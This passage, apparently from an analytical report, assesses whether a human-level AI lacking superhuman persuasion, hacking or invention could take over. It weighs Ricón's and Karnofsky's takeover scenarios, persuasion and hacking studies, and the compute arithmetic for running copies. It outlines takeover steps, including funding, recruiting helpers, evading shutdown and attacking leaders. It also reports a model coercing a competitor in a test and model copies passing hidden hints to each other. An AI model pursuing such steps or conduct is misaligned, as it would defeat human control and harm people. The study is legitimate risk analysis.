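The summer gap is so small that two equally skilled teams would show a gap at least as large about 94 percent of the time. But four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and people took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

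On August 20, a bot was in first place in the open Metaculus Cup, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. The forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026), who now works with an AI forecasting company, reported this in *Tetlock Among the Machines* and said he had changed his mind. A year earlier he had written that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In November the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions.

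AI forecasters have reached the level of the best humans, but it is too early to know whether they will keep improving. If their rapid climb is followed by several years of near-ties, that would suggest people were already close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, while continued improvement would suggest they were not. One season with a statistically insignificant change is too little evidence to tell which is happening.

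Most contest questions also differ from those a strategist must answer. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the open problems, for example how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Anyone planning a takeover would constantly need such forecasts, because choosing an action means comparing what would happen with and without it.

### Have people found the easy patterns already?

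Curtis Yarvin, a programmer and political writer, thinks that being much more intelligent than the smartest people alive would add little. In *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, published in his newsletter Gray Mirror, he describes intelligence as a way of finding patterns in the world and argues that few remain for anything much smarter than a very smart human to find. In another essay, quoted in *Set Sail For Fail?*, he argues that this is because the most useful patterns are the simplest, and so the easiest to find. A person understands addition much better than a cat does, he writes, but a superintelligence would not understand it much better than a person does.

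Yarvin adds that intelligence cannot make up for ignorance. He borrows the physicist Richard Feynman's example of people trying to work out the length of the Emperor of China's nose when none of them has seen it. A superintelligence could study portraits of the emperor's relatives and analyze their DNA, and might well guess better than any person, but the emperor's doctor would still get a more accurate answer by measuring the nose with calipers.

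The nose is a good example, and the same limit applies to many things an AI plotting against people would want to know, such as what a general privately intends. Yarvin's wider claim has held up poorly. He illustrated it with computer security, writing that even infinite intelligence would not be infinitely better at finding servers that an attacker could take over with a simple web request. A reader replied that Log4Shell, a flaw that allowed this kind of attack, had been in widely used public code for years before anyone noticed. AI has since found many flaws in the Linux kernel, which skilled people had been able to inspect for decades. Simple patterns can also stay hidden for a very long time. Another commenter on the essay points out that humanity went thousands of years without the logarithm.

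Ricón accepts Yarvin's argument for society at large, but not for software. He quotes a story by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, who wanted to convey how confusing it would feel to fight a smarter opponent. In the story, an AI throws cupcakes at a puppy in a carefully heated room. A few days later civil war breaks out in Brazil, and an article eventually traces the war to an internet meme about the incident. Ricón is "very skeptical" that anyone could model the world well enough to start a war this way on purpose.

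Ricón expects unpleasant surprises wherever an AI can simulate a system accurately, as it can with games and computer code. The Pegasus spyware, for instance, took over phones by building a working computer inside the software that decoded an image. Societies can't be simulated that accurately. Hitler was a gifted speaker, but he depended on Germans' existing anger about the First World War, and many accidents could have stopped him. Ricón thinks no amount of persuasion could have made Germans care about paperclips. He also thinks a superintelligence could not have predicted that the QAnon conspiracy theory would catch on as it did.

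A plan that depends on a long chain of social events can easily fail even when each step is fairly reliable. If a plan has 20 steps and each has a 90 percent chance of going as intended, the whole plan works about 12 percent of the time. This problem is worse for an AI that cannot hack than for the AI in most takeover stories. Code is among the most predictable things an AI can work on, and without hacking the AI must mostly deal with people, who are harder to predict.

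### Learning from very little data

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story "That Alien Message" claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though it might still favor Newton's simpler theory of gravity. It might even guess general relativity from the first frame if it could also see a bent blade of grass.

The physicist titotal rebutted this in detail in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*. Newton's theory holds that all masses attract each other, but two apples falling in a video don't visibly approach each other. To explain their fall by mutual attraction, the AI would have to suppose that something off screen is some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on things, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

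The attraction between the apples is also far too weak to see. For two 100-gram apples half a meter apart, titotal calculates a force of about two trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, ten billion times as hard. In ten seconds, gravity alone would move each apple by roughly a billionth of a meter. The essay gives about a tenth of that, apparently because titotal forgot to divide the force by the apple's mass, but correcting this doesn't change the conclusion. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a purpose-built balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

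General relativity is even harder to detect. Its early support came from a discrepancy of about a hundredth of a degree per century in Mercury's orbit and from the slight bending of starlight during a solar eclipse. More video of the apple wouldn't help, because the two-thousandth frame adds almost nothing to the first twenty. At the end of the essay, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made with software that includes neither theory of gravity.

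Yudkowsky's defenders reply that a physicist is the wrong model for such a mind. They argue that an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power could consider every possible theory in order of simplicity. They estimate that general relativity takes less than a kilobyte to write down, while a single image contains megabytes, so in principle the data could rule out a huge number of rival theories. The discussion on the LessWrong copy of *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity* included a dispute over which theory of gravity is simpler, and titotal thought Newton's plainly was, because it takes far fewer symbols and doesn't require curved spacetime.

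Both sides have a point, because they mean different things by learning. A mind that listed every short theory would include general relativity. But to act on that theory, the mind would need a reason to prefer it to the others on the list, and the apple provides none. Even megabytes of pixels don't help if the competing theories predict the same pixels.

As titotal admits, no real AI would start from three frames of video. It would start with most of what people have written down, including the results of Cavendish's experiment. The shortage of data therefore matters mainly for unrecorded facts and for new inventions, which people or machines have to test physically.

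### Control instead of prediction

Critics of Heninger's pinball analysis accept its arithmetic but disagree with the lesson he drew from it. Heninger noted that professionals catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flipper, and that they avoid the disks as much as they can. He took this as evidence that chaos limits a player's skill. His critics concluded, more convincingly, that a player can score extremely well without ever predicting 12 bounces.

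Fast correction can reduce the need for prediction. An engineer can make a pendulum balance upside down by shaking its pivot up and down very quickly, without forecasting where it would otherwise fall. Hot plasma in a fusion reactor is unstable, and control systems hold it in place by adjusting magnetic fields faster than it can escape. Likewise, if the planner in the 20-step plan notices each failure and gets one more independent try at that step, the chance of success per step rises from 90 to 99 percent, and the chance for the whole plan rises from about 12 to about 82 percent.

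Good plans also avoid relying on events nobody can foresee. A farmer who can't predict next summer's rain can dig a reservoir. Likewise, an AI that wanted influence over a government would do better to make itself useful to every party than to try to engineer one election result through a long chain of small events.

People flew to the Moon despite chaos, so chaos does not make ambitious plans impossible. It would protect us from a superintelligence only if humans had already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, which is very hard to believe while science is still advancing.

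Controlling a chaotic system, however, requires frequent adjustment. AI Impacts points out that people can influence the weather somewhat, such as by seeding clouds, but steering it would require daily adjustments as new uncertainties grew. An agent that loses contact with such a system soon loses its influence over it. Opponents can adjust too, and a moderately intelligent person who reassesses a problem every morning can undo much clever planning.

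An AI without persuasion, hacking or invention can't rely on long-range prediction, because nobody can, and it has fewer ways than most agents to keep steering events toward its goal. How much this limits it depends on what it is connected to. An AI that runs a company's deliveries can correct its mistakes every hour with the company's full approval, while one that can only send an occasional message to a stranger has to guess right the first time.

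## What an AI could do without the three abilities

José Luis Ricón's essay *Set Sail For Fail?* is the fullest attempt to work out what an AI could do without extraordinary powers. Ricón imagines an AI with an internet connection, a hostile goal and no working safeguards. It cannot use advanced nanotechnology or manipulate people better than the best human con artist. He also rules out scientific discoveries that would radically empower it, so its weapons would look familiar to a present-day engineer, as an affordable hypersonic airplane would. The AI can run on more hardware and improve itself somewhat, but not recursively, and it starts out close to the best possible.

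He assumes the AI still reacts quickly, starts out knowing all public data, remembers whatever it learns later, and can make plans that would take people too long to work out.

Ricón's AI is stronger than the one considered here. By his definition, it understands the world far more accurately than a person does, at least on subjects that matter in a contest over resources, while a human-level AI plans only about as well as a skilled professional. Ricón also leaves the AI able to hack, and he expects it to start with hacking. His scenarios therefore need a second test without these advantages.

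The planning advantage may be smaller than it sounds. Ricón thinks an AI could predict large social processes only about as well as a very smart person with some specialized software. The AI could still produce many complicated plans quickly, but that is mostly an advantage in speed.

Ricón expects the details of the plans made by the AI he describes to be strange but the main steps to be predictable. It would gather resources, protect itself, find a way to give people orders and probably build robots. Some people would object to listing scenarios because we can be confident that a much smarter agent will reach its goal even if we don't know how, which Yudkowsky calls "Vingean uncertainty". Someone in the tenth century, asked to list ways of cooling a room, would not have thought of air conditioning. Ricón replies that air conditioning would have surprised them because it uses physics they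 didn't know, and his AI has no unknown physics to use. His argument is stronger for a human-level AI, since people can usually follow the plans of someone about as clever as themselves.

### From money to robots

Most of Ricón's scenarios begin with the AI getting money. It could sell books, run software companies, promote cryptocurrencies or extort businesses. People already do all of these things, sometimes anonymously. One cryptocurrency project, whose founder went only by "Zeus", reached a market value of more than a billion dollars. In 2021 a meat-packing company paid hackers $11 million to get its American operations running again.

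The AI could then hire staff through a company, like the reclusive founder described earlier, or offer strangers rewards for tasks, as a computer system does in the novel *Daemon*. These helpers would obtain robots for it. Other scenarios involve violence, such as attacking many military leaders at once or tampering with weapons during manufacture. The table shows which of the excluded abilities each step needs.

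| Step | Excluded ability it uses | Weak reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling books or software | Some persuasion | Works, at ordinary profits | Works only if buyers need no convincing |
| Promoting cryptocurrencies | Persuasion | Works occasionally, as it does for people | Fails |
| Extorting businesses | Hacking | Works occasionally | Fails |
| Hiring staff under a false identity | Persuasion | Works until someone gets suspicious | Fails, though plain job offers remain |
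| Buying existing robots | None | Works | Works |
| Developing better robots | Invention | Slow, and needs experts on site | Fails unless employees do the inventing |
| Attacking leaders | Hacking and persuasion | Possible but very risky | Mostly fails |
| Tampering with weapons | Hacking | Difficult | Fails |

Under the weak reading, the AI could still take almost every step Ricón describes, because he chose steps that people have taken or could take. Under the strict reading, it could only operate like a small business, selling things at a listed price, hiring people at the going rate and buying robots from a catalog.

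Even on the weak reading, the steps don't lead to a takeover. The least plausible step is turning money into power. Curtis Yarvin, whose argument Ricón recounts, imagined a human villain who gets rich by following an AI's advice, and doubted that even a fortune like Jeff Bezos's could buy political control. Ricón objects that an AI carrying out its own plans would be faster than a human following instructions and wouldn't have to coordinate with anyone, which is true but doesn't change what money can buy.

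Ricón also says that ordinary persuasion and bribery would be enough. In his account, the AI needs to win over only one person, who can then hire thugs. Alternatively, it can build robots over time. But an AI with a gang is roughly as powerful as a rich criminal, and governments have a lot of experience dealing with them. Ricón concedes that without nanotechnology the AI would not be an immediate danger.

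Hacking often depends on manipulating people too. According to Ricón, operators generally keep the systems that control nuclear power stations off the internet. He expects that for some years attackers will get into such isolated computers only by tricking or exploiting someone with access. An AI with professional hacking skills but only ordinary persuasive skills would struggle to reach the most dangerous machines.

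Causing a catastrophe requires less capability than taking over does. The forum post *Weak AGIs Kill Us First* argues that people worry too much about AI that can invent technology a decade ahead of its time, and too little about a weaker AI that could bribe people into starting a nuclear war. The post doesn't explain whom the AI would bribe, or why nobody would report the bribes. One commenter added that an AI would not want to wipe out humanity until it had robots good enough to maintain the infrastructure it runs on.

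That comment shows that the AI's options depend heavily on the hostile goal Ricón assumes. An AI that wants to keep existing must avoid most of the destructive options until it no longer needs people. One that only wants to make Earth uninhabitable, and doesn't care whether it survives, could try them as soon as it had the chance. This makes it more dangerous, but also likely to act early, while people can still stop it.

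### Hitler as a test of persuasion

*Superintelligence FAQ* (Scott Alexander, 2016) uses Hitler to illustrate how much an AI could achieve if it persuaded people as well as the best human. Alexander argues that Hitler took over a continent by combining skillful oratory with an understanding of people's darkest prejudices, so a superintelligence should be able to do at least as much. His example for programming is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who became a multibillionaire after posting the design on an internet forum.

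Alexander picked both examples because they succeeded, which makes them weaker evidence. Many gifted speakers never ran a country, and most people who post designs on forums don't get rich. Nakamoto's fortune also came from an invention, so we can learn little from it about an AI that can't invent. Ricón replied that Hitler needed luck and a public that was already angry.

*Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) measured the effect of Hitler's speeches on the Nazi vote. Between March 1927 and March 1933, he made 455 public appearances to a total audience of at least 4.5 million, counting repeat visitors each time. Over roughly the same period, his party's share of the vote grew from less than 3 percent to more than 37 percent, which makes the speeches look very effective.

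To measure the effect of Hitler's campaign visits, Selb and Munzert matched places he visited with places he had been about equally likely to visit but didn't, and compared how the vote changed in each from one election to the next. Most of the estimated effects were within one percentage point of zero. The only clearly positive effect came in the presidential runoff of April 1932, which Hitler lost. That campaign lasted six days, and he flew around the country to make 21 appearances.

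The study measures local votes, so it could miss an effect that spread through the whole country at once. Selb and Munzert say the speeches may also have helped to raise money and recruit members. The study also doesn't cover private persuasion, such as the negotiations that ended with President Hindenburg appointing Hitler chancellor in January 1933. Still, the study supports Ricón more than Alexander. Selb and Munzert point to mass unemployment, weak institutions and a public that had lost faith in the established parties. They add that Nazi propaganda took full effect only once the party was gaining control of the state and the mass media.

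If the Nazis could rise without exceptional persuasion, limiting an AI to ordinary persuasion removes less of the danger than Alexander's example suggests. An AI could join a movement that was already growing. Even Ricón, who doubts that a campaign for paperclips could have won over Germany, allows that Hitler could have gained power with his real program and then switched to paperclips. But the AI would still need a position like Hitler's as party leader, which is hard to get without ever appearing in person.

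### How persuasive AI is now

Since Ricón wrote his essay, researchers have compared AI directly with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and the best of them could win £1,000.

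The table gives the average shift in opinion, in points, compared with people who chatted about something unrelated.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

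The coaching didn't help debaters much, even though it let them practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

In 2022 Ricón doubted that anyone could raise manipulation to superhuman levels. He argued that advertisers and salespeople have had strong reasons to look for powerful techniques, so there are probably few left to find. He said a surprisingly effective technique would make him more likely to change his mind. The AI in these experiments beat the best humans by supplying far more information, not by using such a technique. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed,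 its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Ricón was wrong to set the limit at the best human con artist, at least for short text conversations, where real systems now exceed it. But he was apparently right that there was no secret method of persuasion for a smarter mind to discover. The tie at human speed also shows that an AI can be superhuman at persuasion without writing better arguments than a person, sentence for sentence.

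An earlier and larger study suggests that persuasiveness depends heavily on how developers train and instruct a model. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Making the model larger or tailoring its messages to the individual mattered less. The weaker effect of tailoring counts against the idea of an AI that manipulates people by reading each person's character. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

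Getting people to act against their own interests is much harder than changing their answers in a survey. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) found that talking to an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but the AI's effects on attitudes did not predict its effects on behavior. In the fourth experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers increased it by about 7. Signing a petition or donating a few pence is a much smaller act than helping an anonymous employer commit a crime.

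*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) comes closer to that situation. Persuaders tried to steer quiz takers, who earned money for right answers, toward either right or wrong ones. Language models were more persuasive overall than humans with a cash incentive. But the quiz takers had little to lose from a wrong answer and no time to ask a friend.

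Most of the effect also wears off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three of those experiments again, usually about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An AI that needed loyal helpers for several years would have to keep persuading them, and they would have plenty of time to talk to other people. But it could talk to them every day, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

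All these participants agreed to join a study and talked to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that friends, doctors and other people an audience already trusts might do better than the persuaders they tested. Someone deciding whether to obey a suspicious order would probably ask a colleague first.

### How well AI hacks and invents now

The weak reading is even less realistic for hacking. The best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks around early 2024, according to the UK government's AI Security Institute. In 2026, the institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview access to a network and told it to attack, and the model carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable systems.

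Ordinary hacking exploits programmers' mistakes in code. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the harder task of finding flaws in the mathematics that the code relies on. One target was HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before Mythos Preview found a symmetry in its mathematical structure that nobody had exploited. Breaking the smallest version was thought to take about 2⁶⁴ steps, but the new attack takes about 2³⁸, which is 67 million times fewer.

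The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The Anthropic researcher who ran it was not an expert in that branch of cryptography, and mostly advised on project management. Two copies of the model looked into the key idea, and one dismissed it as unworkable before the other got it to work.

The other target was a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that had 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the full 10. At first the model wrote that no improvement was possible, and it later tried to switch to a different cipher. After a few messages urging it to keep going, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct.

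Neither attack gives anyone control of anything, because no one had deployed HAWK, its larger versions remain impractical to break, and the AES attack requires an impossible amount of data and works only on a weakened cipher. Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software its researchers tried, which matters more for Ricón's scenarios. Defenders can use this ability too. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Anthropic gave Apple, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organizations early access so that they could repair their code before similar models became widely available. Whether attackers or defenders gain more will depend largely on how quickly people install the repairs.

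The HAWK result also makes hacking harder to separate from invention, because the model did original research by discovering an unknown symmetry, then used it to build a new attack. A computer can check this kind of invention in hours, but someone would have to build and test a better robot, so the result doesn't show that an AI could invent one.

### Can an AI lack these abilities completely?

The strict reading is hard to reconcile with human-level AI. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its hacking ability came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently. A programmer who understands how a system works can often see how to break it, and developers would want these same skills in a useful assistant.

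Bargaining seems to come with general ability in the same way. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) describes a test in which the model ran a business. It turned a competitor into a customer that depended on it for supplies, then threatened to cut them off to control prices. This requires understanding what the other side needs, but no special charm. Any AI that can plan and write could do some of this kind of bargaining.

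In a normal week, an office manager talks a supplier into an earlier delivery, finds a way around a broken booking system and makes a spreadsheet for a task that no existing software handles. These are small acts of persuasion, hacking in the loosest sense, and invention. An AI that could do none of them would not do cognitive work about as well as a skilled professional, so it would not be human-level AI as defined here. The strict reading still helps show which steps in a scenario depend on which ability, but nobody is likely to build an AI that fits it.

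A narrow system like the trading program described earlier could satisfy the strict reading, but it would not be human-level AI. A capable AI could also behave as if it lacked the abilities because safeguards stopped it from using them. That would be a success for AI safety, but Ricón assumes that safety research has failed.

Isolating an AI is another way to keep it from using its abilities. In *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander imagines sealing a superintelligence in a cave with no internet connection, where it would be "possibly safe but definitely useless". People would want to ask it for a cancer cure, and if they manufactured the drug it designed and gave it to millions of patients, the AI would affect the outside world. A human-level AI would also affect the world if its owners regularly followed its advice, even if it never hacked a computer or tried to persuade anyone.

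## Whether numbers and speed could replace superior intelligence

One human-level AI in one office has little power. But anyone with its files and enough computers can run a second copy, or a millionth. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, built an argument on this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay he published on his blog, Cold Takes, in 2022. He thinks AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity, because there could be so many of them. The argument goes roughly like this:

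1. Developers build an AI that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer.
2. Building it takes far more computing power than running it, so the machines that trained it can run a vast number of copies.
3. The copies earn money and do research, which pays for more hardware and makes each copy cheaper to run. Their number reaches the billions.
4. The copies coordinate with each other against people.
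5. They find a place to operate where people can't shut them down.
6. A hostile population about as large and skilled as humanity can overpower it.

Karnofsky assumes premise 4 because he wants to know what would happen if AIs turned on people. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. Unlike those humans, who would own their planet, the copies would run on computers that people own, so much depends on premise 5.

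### Three hundred million copies

Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computation a transformative AI would need. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years, which is equivalent to running some 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times Google's workforce and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

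The inputs are very uncertain. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. Changing only that figure to the central estimate would reduce the number of copies to about 30 million. He notes that using the central estimates throughout would give more than 300 million, because training would then take more computing power too. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that examines his essay, notes that 10³⁰ operations would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of what the world produces in a year. Computing gets cheaper, but a developer would have to spend an enormous amount before it had the machines to run so many copies.

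### The memory objection

Ricón accepts the essence of Karnofsky's essay but disputes its count of AI copies. In an appendix to *Set Sail For Fail?*, he objects that chips need enough memory to hold a running model as well as enough speed to run it, and he uses GPT-3 to show how much this matters. By his figures, the 1,024 chips that trained GPT-3 perform about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, and GPT-3 needs 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token (a word or piece of a word). The chips therefore seem able to run about 86,000 copies, each producing a token per second. Ricón gives 125,000, which appears to be a slip.

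GPT-3's weights, the numbers its training produced, take up 350 gigabytes. The 1,024 chips have 32 gigabytes of memory each, or 32,768 in total, so they can hold only 93 sets of weights. The first calculation suggested more than 900 times as many. A few weeks earlier, *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), on the blog Windows on Theory, had made the similar point that models need dozens of chips just to store their parameters and would therefore be hard to copy in large numbers.

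The flaw in the objection is counting each loaded set of weights as one copy. Companies use one set to serve many users at once, which engineers call batching. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes how this works for the open model Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. To produce the next token, the chips have to read all 500 gigabytes of weights from memory, which takes just under a thousandth of a second. With the same read, they can work out the next token for hundreds of other users too. Each user adds only working notes on the conversation so far, which take up about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens.

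Suppose *B* users each want a reply of 1,000 tokens. In Epoch AI's simplified model, moving data takes 868 + 0.5*B* milliseconds and calculating takes 1.5*B* milliseconds. The chips can do both at once, so the slower job determines the total time. The two take equally long when *B* is about 870. With fewer users, the chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and another user adds little time. With more users, the limit is calculation, which is what Karnofsky counted.

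Batching therefore removes most of the objection. The notes for 870 users take up about 244 gigabytes, and the rack has 13,400 gigabytes of memory. Someone running GPT-3 on Ricón's chips would load fewer than 93 sets of weights and use the remaining memory for notes. Each conversation would have its own task and record of what had happened, so it would count as a separate copy in a takeover.

Memory is still a constraint on long tasks. When users supply 25,000 tokens instead of 8,000, the break-even point falls from about 870 users to 130. With 128,000 tokens, Epoch AI estimates that the same chips produce only a fortieth as much output. This would hamper conspiring AIs more than chatbots, since an AI carrying out a plan over several months would have to keep track of a lot.

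### How many copies run now

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were probably running at any given time in August 2025. They compare this to a small nation but give the comparison little weight because they doubt that one AI instance will ever closely resemble one person.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, estimates how many people it would take to match GPT-5's output, which it puts at about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through the equivalent of 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5 matched about 80 million people by volume. But it needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which makes the same output equal to the work of between 2.4 and 24 million people. Combining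 the two methods gave about 7 million workers, and only for tasks that AI could already do.

The estimate of 200,000 instances is hard to reconcile with an output of 19 trillion tokens a day. That output is 220 million tokens a second, so each instance would have to write 1,100 tokens a second, about 30 times faster than users of leading models usually see. Either an "instance" serves many users at once, or the estimate is too low.

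*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, gives a rougher estimate of 6.8 million digital workers for the whole world, based partly on what customers pay for AI. In its work on batching, Epoch AI calculates that the newest Nvidia chips, which made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second running Kimi K2.6. That would sustain between 14 million and 570 million conversations at once, at 35 tokens a second each.

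| Source | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It*, August 2025 | Instances of GPT-5 running at once | 200,000 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Human workers that OpenAI could match | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
| 01.me, March 2026 | AI workers worldwide | 6.8 million |
| Calculated from Epoch AI, May 2026 | Conversations that the newest Nvidia chips could sustain | 14 to 570 million |
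| Karnofsky, 2022 | Copies that the training hardware could run for a year | 300 million |

The strongest models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, so the same chips would run fewer copies of them. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose more than sixteenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size more than triples every year. If that capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, the number of possible conversations would pass the world's five billion people of working age between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030, so the size of the AI population is no longer the weak point in Karnofsky's argument.

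### What a crowd can do with ordinary skills

Karnofsky's AIs might set up a base that people can't shut down by recruiting human allies to rent property and servers in their own names. They might also exploit security holes to secretly use a company's computers while making them appear to be doing the company's work. These steps involve persuasion and hacking, but he expects ordinary skill to be enough, because security holes are common and reasonably competent people find many of them.

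Numbers can make up for some lack of skill. Suppose one person in a thousand would agree to rent a warehouse for an anonymous client with a strange story. An AI that asked ten people would have about a 1 percent chance of recruiting anyone, while a million copies asking one person each would recruit about 1,000. But the other 999,000 people would also know about the request. If only one in a hundred of them told the police, there would be about 10,000 reports.

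Numbers help more with hacking than with persuasion, since thousands of copies can search published code for flaws without anyone noticing. On the strict reading, where the AI can't hack or persuade at all, numbers don't help with either. A million such copies would do the work their customers pay for, and would have a secure base only if someone gave them one.

### A company that thinks a hundred times faster

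Ricón thinks one system would be dangerous enough, and he would base the argument on speed, memory and planning instead of population. He gives several reasons why a company like Google isn't as efficient as it could be. Its engineers can't also be its lawyers and accountants, and nobody can remember all of its code. Staff spend much of their time in meetings because they can't share thoughts directly. Some quit, some play office politics, and the company needs more managers to manage other managers as it grows.

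He then imagines that everyone at the company is telepathic, remembers as much as they like and thinks 100 times faster than normal. He believes this company could pose an existential risk, given enough time. Google has more than 100,000 employees, so the imaginary version would do at least 10 million years of thinking every year, even though nobody was any cleverer.

If "human-level" describes the quality of each mind's work, the fast company is still human-level. In Bostrom's terms, it would also be both a speed superintelligence and a collective one. It might even meet the demanding standard of Genewein and colleagues, under which a superintelligence does in about a year what tens of thousands of experts could do in ten. That is a few hundred thousand years of expert work, far less than the company does in one calendar year.

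More hours of work don't always produce an insight. Ricón quotes the mathematician George Pólya, who once told a class that a theorem was unproved and might be difficult. Five minutes later one of the students, John von Neumann, wrote a proof on the blackboard. Ricón isn't sure whether enough undergraduates with enough time could achieve anything von Neumann could. Numbers probably help most when each attempt takes little effort and someone can quickly recognize the right one. Identical copies of an AI also don't always make the same mistakes. When Mythos Preview attacked HAWK, one copy dismissed the key idea and another made it work. A takeover would also consist largely of ordinary work, such as buying, hiring and keeping watch, that doesn't require von Neumann's ability.

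Thinking faster helps less when a plan involves waiting. If a project normally spends a tenth of its time waiting for deliveries, experiments or other people, an AI that thinks 100 times faster would finish it only about nine times faster, because 1/(0.1 + 0.9/100) is about 9.2. If the project normally spends half its time waiting, the same AI would still need about half the original time.

Speed also trades off against numbers, because both use the same hardware. Epoch AI explains that once a rack is working at full capacity, adding users slows the replies to all of them. In May 2026, users of leading models typically received between 30 and 60 tokens a second, roughly four to seven times Epoch AI's estimate of the speed of human thought, whereas Ricón assumes a hundredfold speed.

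### The cost of working together

Ricón's company loses no performance to coordination, but real teams of AI agents lose a lot. *Silo-Bench* (2026) compares agents that each hold part of the information with a single agent that holds all of it. The success rates of teams of two were 15 to 49 percent lower than the single agent's. On the harder tasks, those of teams of 50 were 80 to 100 percent lower. The agents collected the information but failed to put it together.

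In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a group from 10 agents to 20 usually increased the total output of competent models, but every model became less efficient per agent. GPT-5-mini's efficiency fell from 95 to 30 percent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also found that adding agents helps at first and then brings diminishing returns. According to *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), self-organizing teams have problems familiar from computer networks, such as conflicting versions of the same work and delays caused by the slowest member.

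These results weaken the idea that a million copies would accomplish a million times as much as one. They apply less to work that divides into independent pieces, where agents hardly need to talk to each other. Coordination overhead may also shrink as developers find better ways to organize agents, since AIs don't have to communicate as slowly as people do.

Sharing what one copy learns with all the others is harder than sending messages, but developers already do something like it in training. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing system trained with many separate instances that engineers keep synchronized. The commenter concludes that a very large number of copies can stay synchronized, and that the only question is how much efficiency is lost.

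### Would the copies take the same side?

Copies of an AI that are able to work together may not want to. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* gives two reasons to expect cooperation. Copies with the same training should be good at predicting each other, and developers would train them for teamwork. But the post also cites Sotala's view that designers would have to build in shared goals and remove self-interest to make copies act as one. The post adds that people have lived together for hundreds of thousands of years and still often can't predict each other or make promises that others trust.

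Copies of an AI model seem to understand each other unusually well. In *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), isolated instances tried to pass each other hints about a word, and pairs from the same model did consistently better than pairs from different models.

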